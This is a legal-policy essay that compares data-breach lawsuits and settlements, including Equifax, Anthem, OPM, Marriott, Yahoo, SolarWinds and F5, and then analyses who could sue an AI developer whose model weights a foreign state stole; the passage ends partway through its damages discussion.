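News reports have valued the Equifax settlement at anything from $380.5 million to $1.5 billion. The class action and the regulators' cases ended in July 2019 with overlapping agreements, and each figure includes a different combination of payments.

| Reported value | What it includes |
|---|---|
| $380.5 million | $300 million for consumers and administration, plus $77.5 million in legal fees and up to $3 million in legal expenses |
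| $425 million | The $300 million, plus up to $125 million more if consumers' claims for losses exceeded it |
| $575 million | The $300 million, plus $175 million for the states and a $100 million federal penalty |
| $700 million | The $575 million, plus the possible extra $125 million |
| $1.5 billion | The $380.5 million and the possible $125 million, plus $1 billion that Equifax had to spend on security and technology |

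*Federal Court Upholds Settlement Requiring Equifax to Pay for Data Breach* (2021), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes a $425 million class settlement and a "related" $575 million settlement with regulators. Adding the two would count the same $300 million twice. The $380.5 million is the best figure to compare with Anthem's $115 million, because Equifax had to pay that much into the class fund whatever happened.

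Equifax offered class members several years of credit monitoring, or up to $125 if they already had it. The agreement initially set aside $31 million for the cash payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full, or about one in 600 of those affected. Many people understood the offer as a promise of $125, and millions applied. Within days of the announcement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was urging people to choose the monitoring instead. People who had lost money could claim up to $20,000, and they could also claim for time spent dealing with the breach.

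Appeals by objectors had put the Equifax cash payments on hold, so EPIC's complaint in June 2021 that the company had "so far failed" to pay the $125 was unfair about the timing. Nobody had been guaranteed the full amount, and when payments went out in late 2022, many people who had chosen cash reported receiving only a few dollars.

Carlton Fields' *Eleventh Circuit Approves Largest, Most Comprehensive Data Breach Recovery in U.S. History* reports that the appeals court upheld the settlement except for extra payments to the class representatives. The title comes from the trial court's order, which called the settlement the largest recovery in a data breach case "by several orders of magnitude". That is an exaggeration, since the fund was about 3.3 times the size of Anthem's, and even the $1.5 billion figure is only 13 times as large. The victims' lawyers may have written the phrase themselves,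 because Judge Thrash had asked them to draft the order. The appeals judges assumed that he adopted the draft word for word. They criticised the practice but found no unfairness in this case, because Thrash had already made his decision and had heard the objectors.

### What regulators obtained

Equifax's payments to regulators were large compared with the cash its victims received. It paid $175 million to 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, and a $100 million penalty to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The FTC collected no penalty, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair practices.

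Anthem paid regulators less than it paid to settle the class action. It paid the federal health department $16 million and had to correct its security, the American Hospital Association reported. In 2020 it paid $39.5 million to a group of more than 40 states. The three settlements total $170.5 million, or about $2.16 for each person affected.

The states kept their settlement money rather than passing it on to victims. New Hampshire received $365,166, about 55 cents for each of the 667,866 residents whose records were stolen. State law sends such payments to an account that funds consumer protection work. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *New Hampshire Joins Multistate Settlement Over 2014 Anthem Data Breach* also notes that the deadlines for claiming from the class settlement had already passed.

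Unlike victims, regulators can penalise a company for breaking the law without showing that anyone lost money, so it matters much less in their cases whether the thief was a spy or a fraudster.

### The security spending Anthem and Equifax had to accept

Under the class settlement, Anthem had to nearly triple its annual spending on data security for three years. It had to shorten or otherwise change how long it kept data, fix weaknesses on a schedule and assess its risks every year. An expert hired by the victims would check its annual reports. The agreement with the states also required measures such as two-factor authentication, encryption and network segmentation, along with three years of audits by outside assessors. According to Hunton, the health department's agreement required Anthem to revise its policies and report on its compliance annually for two years.

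The public cannot tell what "nearly triple" meant in dollars, because Koh sealed the amounts and the technical details. Anthem had argued that disclosing them would help hackers and competitors. Several class members objected that they could not judge a promise they were not allowed to read. Others thought Anthem would have improved its security anyway to avoid another lawsuit. Koh answered that the settlement made the improvements a binding obligation, and the victims' lawyers said the spending was new money.

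The settlement required Equifax to spend at least $1 billion over five years on security and related technology. Equifax had already announced plans to invest $1.25 billion in technology and security between 2018 and 2020, so the settlement may have required little extra spending. The main benefit was probably that later management could not quietly cut the budget.

OPM's settlement contained no comparable promise. The victims' lawyers had asked for a court order requiring the agency to improve its security, but dropped that request when they settled.

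### Are the sums large enough to change behaviour?

The $115 million class settlement was a minor expense for Anthem. The company had about $90 billion in revenue in 2017, the year it agreed to settle, so the settlement equaled less than half a day's revenue. By the time of its 2016 agreement with insurance regulators, Anthem had also spent about $260 million responding to the breach. That spending and the $170.5 million it paid in settlements total about $430 million, still under half a percent of one year's revenue.

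The incentive might be weak. If an insurer thinks it has a 2 percent chance each year of a breach like Anthem's, a $115 million settlement would add $2.3 million a year to its expected costs. The threat of a lawsuit would then justify spending at most that much a year on extra security, even if the spending removed the risk completely. Counting the full $430 million raises the limit to $8.6 million a year, which is still small for a company of Anthem's size.

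Equifax bore a much heavier cost. Its fund equaled about 11 percent of its 2018 revenue of $3.4 billion. By spring 2019 it had recorded about $1.4 billion in costs from the breach, roughly half of it set aside for lawsuits and regulators. A company in the same business would be unlikely to treat that sum as a routine expense.

Equifax had only $125 million of cyber insurance, less than a tenth of the $1.4 billion. Reuters reported in 2015 that Anthem, after its breach, could get $100 million of cover only by agreeing to pay the first $25 million of any future incident itself. Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to prevent breaches because the insurer pays part of the cost of a lawsuit, but a higher premium or deductible restores some of that incentive.

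The lawsuit put almost no financial pressure on OPM because the agency's $60 million came from the Judgment Fund, a standing Treasury account that pays claims against the government. OPM did not have to cut programmes to pay the victims. Its director, Katherine Archuleta, had resigned in July 2015, seven years before the settlement. Congressional anger probably frightened other agencies more than the Privacy Act did.

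Research on deterrence provides only indirect evidence. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity theft reports made to the FTC across states from 2002 to 2009. It estimated that state laws requiring organisations to tell people about breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. This suggests that legal obligations can reduce harm, but not necessarily through better security, since people who are notified can also protect themselves.

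A later study by Romanosky, *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), used a database of more than 12,000 incidents. The typical incident cost a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. He concluded that companies might have little reason to invest much more in security. Breaches as large as Equifax's are rare, so an executive setting a budget may reasonably expect a much less expensive one.

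*Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) analyzed more than 230 federal cases from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times higher if people had suffered financial harm, and about six times lower if the company had offered free credit monitoring. The study did not measure whether companies that were sued later improved their security. It also cannot show that offering monitoring prevented lawsuits, since companies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

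The strongest argument that the settlements were large enough is that few people could prove a loss. Anthem's administrator did not expect claims to use up the $15 million set aside for out-of-pocket costs. If that was right, documented losses came to less than 19 cents per class member, while Anthem paid $1.46 per member. OPM offered at least $700 to anyone with a receipt and a plausible explanation, but paid only about 5,000 people. If the law's purpose is to compensate provable financial losses, both organisations paid enough.

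People can document only part of the harm a breach causes. Many victims do not keep receipts, or never learn where a fraudster got their details. The OPM theft also led the CIA to withdraw officers from Beijing, and no class member could claim for that. If a foreign state never uses the records for fraud, an organisation can prevent most of the provable loss by offering free credit monitoring after the theft. Preparing for a lawsuit may therefore be cheaper than preventing the theft.

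## What happened after other thefts blamed on states?

The OPM, Anthem and Equifax cases all settled before a judge had to decide whether the victims could go to trial as a class. Marriott's guests reached that stage, but they lost their class status in 2025 because of a sentence in the terms of a hotel loyalty programme. Other hacked companies paid their victims about as much as Anthem and Equifax did. When a state stole technology instead of personal records, the best-known lawsuits came from shareholders and regulators.

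### Marriott's class action waiver

In 2018 Marriott announced that hackers had broken into the reservation database of its Starwood hotel chain. The hackers were already inside when Marriott bought Starwood in 2016. The breach affected about 133.7 million guest records. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo blamed China that December, and William Barr later listed Marriott with OPM and Anthem as breaches by China.

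In May 2022 a federal judge in Maryland certified classes of about 20 million people in litigation against Marriott, according to Jenner & Block's *Client Marriott Secures Interlocutory Appeal of Class Certification in Multidistrict Litigation*, an announcement by Marriott's own lawyers. LexBlog's *District court partially grants certification of consumer data breach class action* (2022) reports that the judge let the guests claim that they had overpaid for their rooms and seek damages set by statute. He rejected their experts' method for measuring the market value their personal information had lost. He also refused to certify a class seeking a court order on security, partly because he saw no continuing risk of another breach.

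For negligence, the judge certified a class only to decide whether Marriott and its IT contractor, Accenture, owed the guests a duty of care and breached it. Each guest would still have had to prove injury, causation and loss separately.

Every named plaintiff belonged to Starwood's loyalty programme, whose terms required that disputes "be handled individually without any class action". The judge worried that members could not fairly represent guests who had never agreed to those terms, so he limited the classes against Marriott to members. As a result, everyone in those classes had waived the right to take part in a class action.

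An appeals court vacated the certification in 2023. A new trial judge then reinstated all the classes, reasoning that Marriott had given up the class-action waiver by agreeing to combine the lawsuits before trial. A unanimous panel reversed that decision in *Maldini v. Marriott International Inc* (Harris, 2025). It explained that lawsuits combined for pretrial work remain separate cases, and that customers can validly agree not to bring class actions. The waiver also covered the negligence and consumer protection claims, because the guests had provided their data through the programme. The panel rejected the Accenture classes too, because the trial judges had justified them only as a companion to the Marriott classes.

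Harris calls the thieves hackers and never mentions China. The guests can still sue individually, but hardly anyone would, because each claim is for only part of the price of a hotel room.

Victims who rely on the benefit of the bargain may be unable to sue as a class, because the contract that promises security can also contain a class action waiver. Most of Equifax's victims had signed no contract with the company, so they had not waived class actions.

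Marriott's waiver did not bind regulators. In October 2024 the company agreed to pay $52 million to 49 states and the District of Columbia, or about 39 cents for each of the 133.7 million records.

### Yahoo's spies were also thieves

In March 2017 the Justice Department charged four people over a 2014 theft of data on about 500 million Yahoo accounts: two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers who worked with them. According to the indictment, the officers wanted to read the email of journalists, officials and business people. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, also used his access to search users' email for credit card and gift card numbers, and stole contact lists to send spam.

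The Yahoo indictment describes something close to the mix of espionage and identity theft that Judge Williams later dismissed as "fanciful" in the OPM case. It supports the majority's view that a hacker working for a state may still steal on the side. It doesn't prove that China's hackers did so, since Belan was a professional criminal whom the FSB had recruited, and nobody has alleged a similar arrangement at OPM.

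Judge Koh, who had handled the Anthem case, rejected one version of Yahoo's consumer settlement before approving a $117.5 million version in July 2020. Proskauer's *Is your class action settlement reasonable* reports that she calculated Yahoo was paying $0.60 per class member, against Anthem's $1.46. She thought the Yahoo victims had reason to expect more, because the company had suffered several breaches over five years and had denied knowing of any in its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Privacy World's *Court approves class action settlement in In re Yahoo Inc Customer Data* (2020) adds that Yahoo's users waited nearly eight years for free credit monitoring.

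Yahoo therefore paid less per person for what Koh considered worse conduct. Much of the difference is due to class size, since Yahoo's class had about 194 million members and Anthem's had 79 million. The stolen data also differed, because Yahoo mostly lost account details and passwords rather than Social Security numbers. The lawyers received $22.76 million, according to MLex's *Yahoo's $117 million data-breach settlement receives final approval* (2020). That is 19 percent of the fund, compared with 27 percent in the Anthem case.

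Yahoo is an imperfect example of a state hack because the settlement covered several breaches, including one in 2013 that affected all three billion accounts and was not part of the 2017 indictment.

### Sony's hackers published what they took

The Sony Pictures hack of 2014 was unusual because the attackers wanted the stolen files to be public. The US government blamed North Korea and called the attack an attempt to stop the release of *The Interview*, a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The hackers posted employees' personal information online and threatened them and their families by email. Judge Gary Klausner held in 2015 that the posting and threats gave the employees standing to sue, so they did not have to predict how a thief who kept the data secret might later use it.

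Hunton's *Federal court Sony Pictures data breach class action settlement approved* lists the claims that survived Sony's motion to dismiss. The employees could still pursue claims under two California statutes, including one on medical confidentiality, and a negligence claim over Sony's three-week delay in telling them about the breach.

Sony settled within a year of the hack. Insurance Journal (2015) breaks down the maximum of about $8 million into $2.5 million for identity theft losses, $2 million for protective measures, and $3.49 million for the lawyers. An employee could claim up to $10,000 for identity theft and $1,000 for protective measures. Sony also provided free identity theft protection until the end of 2017. The Los Angeles Times' *Settlement in Sony Pictures hacking case gets judge's OK* (2016) reported that the total cost was still unknown when Judge Klausner approved the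 deal in April 2016, because employees could still sign up for the free protection.

Sony's $8 million settlement works out to about $18 per person if 437,000 people were affected, as the Los Angeles Times reported, or $533 if the class was the "at least 15,000" current and former employees that Hunton counted. The smaller count may come from the early complaints, and the larger from a full count of the people named in the files. By either count, Sony offered much more per person than the other companies, probably because any settlement has fixed costs and Sony's class was small.

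### Did it matter that a state was behind the breach?

Two large breaches by ordinary criminals provide a rough comparison. In 2019 a former Amazon engineer, Paige Thompson, took data on about 98 million Americans from the bank Capital One, which later settled for $190 million. In 2021 a hacker took the records of about 76.6 million people from the phone company T-Mobile, which settled for $350 million and promised to spend another $150 million on security.

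| Breach | Whom officials blamed | Class settlement per person |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | Russia, for the 2014 breach | $0.60 |
| Anthem | Hackers in China | $1.46 |
| Capital One | An individual | $1.94 |
| Equifax | China | $2.59 |
| OPM | China | $2.93 |
| T-Mobile | An individual | $4.57 |
| Sony | North Korea | About $18 |

Attribution made no visible difference to these figures. Both criminal breaches fall within the range of the state-linked ones. Without Sony, which is too small to compare, the state-linked settlements average $1.90 and the criminal ones $3.26, but that gap is entirely due to T-Mobile. Capital One, the other criminal breach, is almost the same as the state-linked average, at $1.94.

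T-Mobile may have paid more for reasons unrelated to the hacker. Its breach is the only one in the table that happened after California's law on fixed damages took effect, and hackers had breached the company several times before.

If blaming a state had a modest effect on settlement amounts, seven settlements would be far too few to detect it, especially since the defendants lost different kinds of data and settled under different laws. Anthem and Equifax settled before anyone had publicly charged their attackers. Only OPM, Yahoo and Sony negotiated after US officials had clearly blamed a state. OPM paid $2.93 per person, Yahoo paid $0.60 and Sony paid about $18.

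The table also leaves out Marriott, where no class settlement set an amount, and any case that victims lost or never brought. If blaming a state helps defendants mainly by discouraging lawsuits or getting them dismissed, a comparison of settlements would not show that effect.

### When the thief takes technology

The victims of a theft of personal records are the people the records describe. When a thief takes a company's technology, the people at risk are usually the company's customers or anyone else the thief can use the technology against, and the company may never have held their data.

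RSA, a security company then owned by EMC, sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code every minute. Each token calculates its codes from a secret number called a seed, so anyone who has a token's seed can calculate the same codes. RSA kept copies of the seeds. In March 2011 hackers used a phishing email with an infected spreadsheet to break into RSA and steal information about SecurID. The head of the National Security Agency later told the Senate that China was responsible.

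That June, RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, the defence contractor. Lockheed said it had stopped them before they took any customer, programme or employee data, so it would have had little to claim in court beyond the cost of responding. RSA offered to replace tokens for many of its customers, which gave them much of what they needed without having to prove that RSA had been negligent. EMC recorded a charge of about $66 million for dealing with the breach.

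The SolarWinds attack was more sabotage than theft. The US government says Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds's network management software. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The hackers then broke further into a much smaller group, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Those customers had to search their networks and rebuild systems, and some lost confidential email.

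The Microsoft theft more closely resembles the one at RSA. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China forged logins to other people's email accounts. They used a stolen signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers relied on to recognise genuine logins. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's systems meant that servers for business and government email accepted it too. The hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

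The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major hacks, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. A customer who sued would therefore have found it hard to show which precaution would have kept the key safe.

The State Department had discovered the intrusion using detailed activity logs that Microsoft sold only with its more expensive plans. After public criticism, Microsoft agreed to give those logs to more customers for free. As a customer and regulator, the government thus pressured Microsoft into making a useful security improvement.

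F5's products manage and protect traffic to websites and applications. In August 2025 the company discovered that hackers had been in its systems for a long time. The hackers had taken part of the source code for BIG-IP, its main product line, and details of flaws that F5 was still fixing, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns of 'Catastrophic' Hacks After Cyber Firm F5 Breach* (2025). F5 blamed a nation state but did not name it.

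DiCello Levitt, the law firm leading a suit by F5's investors, cites an allegation that the theft exposed more than 260,000 BIG-IP systems to possible attack. That figure counts potential targets, whether or not hackers broke into them. F5 released software fixes when it announced the breach and said it knew of no attacks that used the undisclosed flaws. A customer who was hacked later would have to show that the intruder learned of the flaw from the stolen files, because another hacker could have found it independently.

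### Why customers might not sue

A customer's contract is often the biggest obstacle to recovering its losses. Business software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost business. Under such a cap, a company that pays $50,000 a year for network software and spends $2 million cleaning up after a hack could recover at most 2.5 percent of its costs, even if it won on every other point.

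Customers also have reasons not to sue. A company that sues has to disclose what the hackers reached and how well it was protected, and the supplier will blame the customer's security where it can. An intelligence agency or defence contractor may be unable to discuss the damage. Many customers depend on the supplier and would rather have its engineers' help, or a discount, than several years of litigation.

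These reasons do not always stop a customer from suing when its loss is large and easy to measure. Delta Air Lines sued the security company CrowdStrike over a faulty software update that grounded thousands of flights in July 2024. Delta put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability at a few million. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence, a common way around such a cap. Delta could easily show whose mistake had caused its losses because no hacker was involved, whereas a customer of RSA or Microsoft would have had to explain what a foreign spy did with a stolen secret.

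People further down the chain may have no contract with the supplier that caps their damages, but they must persuade a court that the supplier owed them a duty of care. Their best precedent may be a case against Accellion, whose file transfer software hackers exploited in late 2020 and early 2021. The plaintiffs won class certification, but the judge limited the class to nominal damages. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that the plaintiffs later hired a new damages expert, but the judge still refused to let the class seek more.

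### Shareholders had an easier loss to prove

When a company discloses a serious breach, its share price often falls, and shareholders can show exactly how much they lost. To recover that money under federal securities law, they must prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Proving that the company had weak security is not enough, and the thief's identity and motives are mostly irrelevant.

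Equifax's shares fell by about a third within days of its announcement. Judge Thrash let the shareholders' main claims proceed in January 2019 because Equifax had told investors it took strong measures to protect data while, according to the complaint, its security was badly deficient. Equifax settled with shareholders for $149 million in 2020, on top of what it paid consumers. Yahoo's shareholders had received $80 million in 2018, and SolarWinds paid its shareholders $26 million in 2023, bringing the total for the three settlements to $255 million.

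Marriott's shareholders sued and recovered nothing. An appeals court held in 2022 that the company had told investors data protection was important but had not claimed that its own protection was good enough. Marriott had also warned them that its systems might not keep up with the risks.

The difference between Equifax and Marriott gives companies an incentive to stop making strong claims about their security instead of improving it. Either can help them avoid a shareholder lawsuit, but saying less is much cheaper. Customers may still demand specific assurances before they buy, so a security company like SolarWinds or F5 has less freedom to keep quiet than a hotel chain.

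Verizon was buying Yahoo's internet business when the breaches became public, and it cut its price by $350 million. This was the biggest financial consequence for Yahoo's owners, at about three times the consumer settlement.

### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The SEC can bring similar claims without waiting for shareholders to sue. In 2018 it fined Yahoo's successor company $35 million because Yahoo had taken about two years to tell investors about the 2014 theft. In October 2023 it sued both SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, over what they had told investors.

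In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but let it continue with its claim about a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds's website, which described strong passwords and access controls that the company allegedly did not have. Mondaq's *SEC dismisses cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that he thought the company's other statements before the attack were too vague to mislead anyone, and that its first reports of the attack were not misleading. He also rejected the SEC's argument that a law on internal accounting controls covers cybersecurity. If he had accepted it, the SEC could have used that law to police a company's passwords even if the company had told investors nothing about them.

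On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. The SEC described this as an exercise of its discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases (*SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown*, 2025). In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases*, the parties cite Engelmayer's ruling, which still stands, as part of the background.

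The SEC had more success against some of the companies hacked through SolarWinds's software. In October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast agreed to pay a total of about $7 million, more than SolarWinds paid the SEC, to settle charges that they had played down how the hackers had affected them.

### When directors can be liable

Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. Any money recovered goes to the company and usually comes from the directors' insurers. Yahoo's former directors and officers settled such claims for $29 million in 2019, and Equifax's for $32.5 million in 2020.

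Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where these claims are very hard to win. Shareholders must show bad faith rather than mere carelessness, for example that directors made no attempt to set up a system for monitoring an important risk, or knowingly ignored signs of trouble.

SolarWinds's shareholders sued, alleging that someone at the company had used the password "solarwinds123" and that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for almost two years before the attack became public. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit in 2022, in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*. The board had given two committees responsibility for cybersecurity, and one of them had received a briefing on it. Glasscock thought the committees' failure to report back was poor oversight but did not show bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision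 in 2023.

Glasscock also noted that successful oversight claims had usually involved companies that broke the law themselves, while SolarWinds was the victim of a crime. He was unsure whether directors could be liable for failing to guard against such a crime, though he did not rule it out in an extreme case. His reasoning helps the directors of any hacked company, whether or not a state was responsible, so SolarWinds's directors did not need to prove that Russia was behind the attack. A Delaware judge had dismissed a similar suit against Marriott's directors in 2021.

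### The F5 lawsuit

F5's shareholders sued in federal court in Seattle in December 2025. The *F5 Complaint* (2025) alleges that misleading statements about the company's security led them to buy shares at "artificially inflated prices". The shareholders point to F5's claim that it offered the industry's most effective security platform, according to *F5 Inc FFIV securities class action*, a page by Hagens Berman, a law firm that represents investors. F5 could answer that this claim was ordinary advertising, like the vague statements that Engelmayer excused in the SolarWinds case.

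F5's shares fell 13.9 percent after it announced the breach on 15 October. Later that month the company forecast revenue growth of 0 to 4 percent for its next financial year, partly because it expected customers to delay purchases. In 2026 DiCello Levitt was leading the investors' case.

The slowdown was milder than F5 had feared. F5 (2026) reported that revenue in the quarter to June 2026 was 11 percent higher than a year earlier. F5 may use this to argue that the breach did little lasting damage. But securities law measures investors' losses mainly by how the share price moved when the news came out and over the following 90 days, so good results nine months later would not cancel those losses.

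F5 waited 67 days after discovering the hackers before it told the public. In September the Justice Department had authorised the delay under a rule that lets companies postpone disclosing an attack if disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. This gives F5 a good answer to the complaint that it should have spoken sooner, one that a company robbed by an ordinary criminal would seldom have. The authorisation would not excuse misleading claims F5 made about its security before it found the hackers, if the investors can show that F5 knew at the time that the claims were wrong.

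## How far would these rulings reach a theft of AI model weights?

These rulings would help a user whose chat records were stolen along with the weights, since she would be in much the same position as Anthem's members. They would do less for a hospital later attacked with the stolen model, which would have to rely on older, broader negligence rules. Those rules protect people from physical injury far better than they protect businesses from financial loss.

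As of early December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have confirmed that a foreign state stole its weights, and no court appears to have ruled on a lawsuit over such a theft. The closest reported activity is distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. US security agencies said in September that six AI firms based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distilled model imitates the original, but its maker never holds the original's weights.

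### What a state would gain

A state that copied the weights would get a finished model without paying to develop it. It could adapt the model for its military or its spies and remove the safeguards. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who has the weights can often strip out the safeguards with very little computing power. The developer could not monitor the stolen copy for dangerous requests, cut off its users, or correct a fault discovered later, as it can with a model on its own computers.

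A developer cannot recall or change stolen weights, whereas RSA could replace the login tokens whose secrets it had lost, and a bank can cancel a card. Birth dates and fingerprints can't be replaced either, but a stolen model becomes less valuable as other developers catch up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in April 2026 that Chinese models with freely available weights would match the hacking abilities of his company's newest model within a year and a half. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, quotes the prediction.

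### One theft and three claimants

Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into an AI developer in California. It copies the weights of the company's most capable model, which the company has not released because the model is so good at hacking. It also takes the chat records of 2 million people who use the company's other models. The developer's security staff had warned managers twice, in writing, that the weights were poorly protected. The company announces the theft, and US officials blame the foreign state. Ten months later, a criminal gang attacks a hospital in Pennsylvania, apparently with a copy of the stolen model.

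Those who want the developer to pay include the hospital, a user in California who had told the chatbot about her depression, and a shareholder who had bought 1,000 shares at $100 and saw the price fall to $86 when the company announced the theft.

### Who would have standing?

The rulings on standing apply to the user almost unchanged, because the thief took information about her. If she sued in federal court in California, she could cite *Black v. IEC Group*, in which the Ninth Circuit compared the release of medical bills to a breach of confidence. That comparison would help her most if the developer had promised to keep her chats private. The developer would answer that the company in *Black* sent out the bills itself, whereas a spy took the chats. If she relied on the risk of fraud instead, she would face the same difficulty as the victims of the OPM breach, since an intelligence service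 might never use her records to steal money.

The theft of the weights adds almost nothing to her claim, because weights do not describe any identifiable person. Models can sometimes reproduce personal details from their training text, so a few people might be able to show that the stolen copy reveals something about them, but most could not.

Members of the public who merely feared what the foreign state might do with the model would have no standing. The substantial-risk argument that worked for victims of the OPM breach fails for weights, because a theft of weights involves no personal files that would identify the people at risk. Even if that argument succeeded, *TransUnion* would rule out damages for a risk that had caused no other harm.

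The attack has already shut down the hospital's computers and cost it money, so the hospital doesn't need to argue about the risk of harm. To have standing, it only has to show a plausible link between that injury and the developer's carelessness. The shareholder has lost money too, and would have no trouble showing standing.

### Why the hospital would want to blame a state

OPM's victims were better off leaving China out of their complaint, because a spy had no obvious reason to commit credit card fraud. The hospital, by contrast, would want to name the foreign state, because a hostile government is the sort of thief that would want a model for its hacking abilities. The Yahoo case also shows that intelligence officers sometimes work with criminals, which could explain how the gang got a copy.

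The developer could adapt Judge Williams's dissent and argue that a government that had stolen a rival's best model would have good reason to keep it to itself, because sharing it with criminals would give away an advantage and might provoke retaliation. The gang therefore probably used some other model. This argument is reasonable, and would be stronger than in the OPM case if nobody had seen the stolen model used elsewhere. The OPM majority could point to victims who had already reported fraud. The hospital would want similar evidence, such as an official statement that the gang had used the stolen copy.

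### Does a developer owe anything to a stranger?

Equifax had no contract with most of its victims, but it held their records. The developer in this example may never have heard of the hospital. None of the breach rulings found a duty to a victim with so distant a connection to the defendant, so the duty Judge Thrash found in the Equifax case extends to the user but not clearly to the hospital.

General negligence law may fill the gap. Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, explains that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care, even if the harm results from someone else's crime. He considers a case in which an insider steals a poorly protected model and uses it to kill many people. The victims could not use product liability, the law on defective goods, because the developer had not sold or distributed the model, but they could sue for negligence.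 A 2024 RAND primer on tort liability for AI had already listed careless storage as something that could expose a developer to lawsuits.

The best precedent Ramakrishnan cites is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, who worked for a Florida newspaper publisher, died in the 2001 anthrax attacks. His widow sued the federal government, alleging that the anthrax had come from a government laboratory with poor security. The Florida Supreme Court recognised a duty to members of the public to guard such material against theft and criminal misuse. The hospital's case has the same structure, because the developer made something dangerous for legitimate reasons and failed to protect it, and a criminal used it against a stranger.

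The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody may hand out anthrax, while companies lawfully publish model weights for anyone to download. The developer could argue that it wasn't negligent in failing to guard something it was free to give away. That argument would be persuasive for a model much like those already available, but much less so here, because the company kept this model private because it considered it dangerous. Anthropic did something similar in 2026, when it delayed the public release of a model because of its hacking abilities.

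Judges can also refuse to recognise a duty for policy reasons. They have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who caught COVID-19 from him, even though such infections were foreseeable. The court was concerned about how many people could bring similar claims, and a California judge could have the same concern about a stolen model, which might harm thousands of organisations. The hospital would also find it difficult to sue in Georgia, because the state's Supreme Court disapproved the idea of a duty "to all the world" in *McConnell*.

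Ramakrishnan thinks courts are less willing to excuse a defendant when a thief steals something dangerous from it and the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. That seems right in principle. Judges limit the liability of car dealers and gun shops partly because they do not want to suppress ordinary sales, but the public gets no comparable benefit from a badly guarded model.

The shareholder can ignore all of this, because her claim depends on what the developer told investors.

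### Tracing the attack to the stolen copy

The rule that a foreseeable crime does not excuse a careless company also applies to the theft of model weights. The developer would argue that it could not have foreseen both the theft and the later attack on the hospital. Thrash rejected the same argument from Equifax because fraud had followed other breaches. No confirmed theft of frontier weights has been followed by a similar attack, which helps the developer in states such as Georgia, where courts look for similar past crimes. But AI companies have published many warnings about how criminals could misuse their models, and Thrash used similar public statements against Equifax.

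Proving what happened would be much harder than showing that it was foreseeable. The hospital would have to prove that better security would probably have prevented the theft, that the gang used the stolen model, and that the gang could not have done the same damage with another model. If a jury thought each of these was 75 percent likely, the chance that all three were true would be about 42 percent. Juries normally consider each point separately instead of multiplying the probabilities, so the hospital might still win, but the developer's lawyers would point out the combined figure.

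The second point is difficult because a developer can log what people ask a model running on its own computers, but not what a thief asks a private copy. Ramakrishnan makes this observation about models whose weights are public, and it applies equally to a stolen one. The third point gets harder with time. If Clark's prediction is right, a gang that attacks ten months after the theft may still need the stolen copy, but one that attacks after two years could probably download something just as good.

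Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, thinks problems of this kind are a reason to hold AI developers liable without proof of negligence. In his example, a developer skips a safety test, and the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is hard when nobody understands how the model works inside. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the rules on causation once a plaintiff has shown serious carelessness. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor might well have drowned before rescuers could reach him, but the court made the shipowner pay in full.

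This helps the hospital prove that better security would have stopped the theft. It helps less in proving which model the gang used, because in the sailor's case everyone knew which ship he had fallen from. Courts have occasionally helped plaintiffs who could not identify the company responsible. In the most famous example, California let women harmed by DES, a pregnancy drug that many companies had sold, recover from manufacturers according to each one's share of the market. But all of those companies had sold the same harmful drug, while the gang might have used a model that its developer had lawfully released.

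The user's problem is simpler. She only has to show that the developer broke a promise to protect her chats and that the intruder took them, if that broken promise is the basis of her claim. To recover losses from fraud, she has to connect the foreign spy to the thief who defrauded her, as victims of the OPM breach would have had to do at trial.

### What each of them could recover

Suppose the user had paid $20 a month for a year and spent $120 on identity protection after the theft. The attack cost the hospital $20 million, most of it from cancelled operations.

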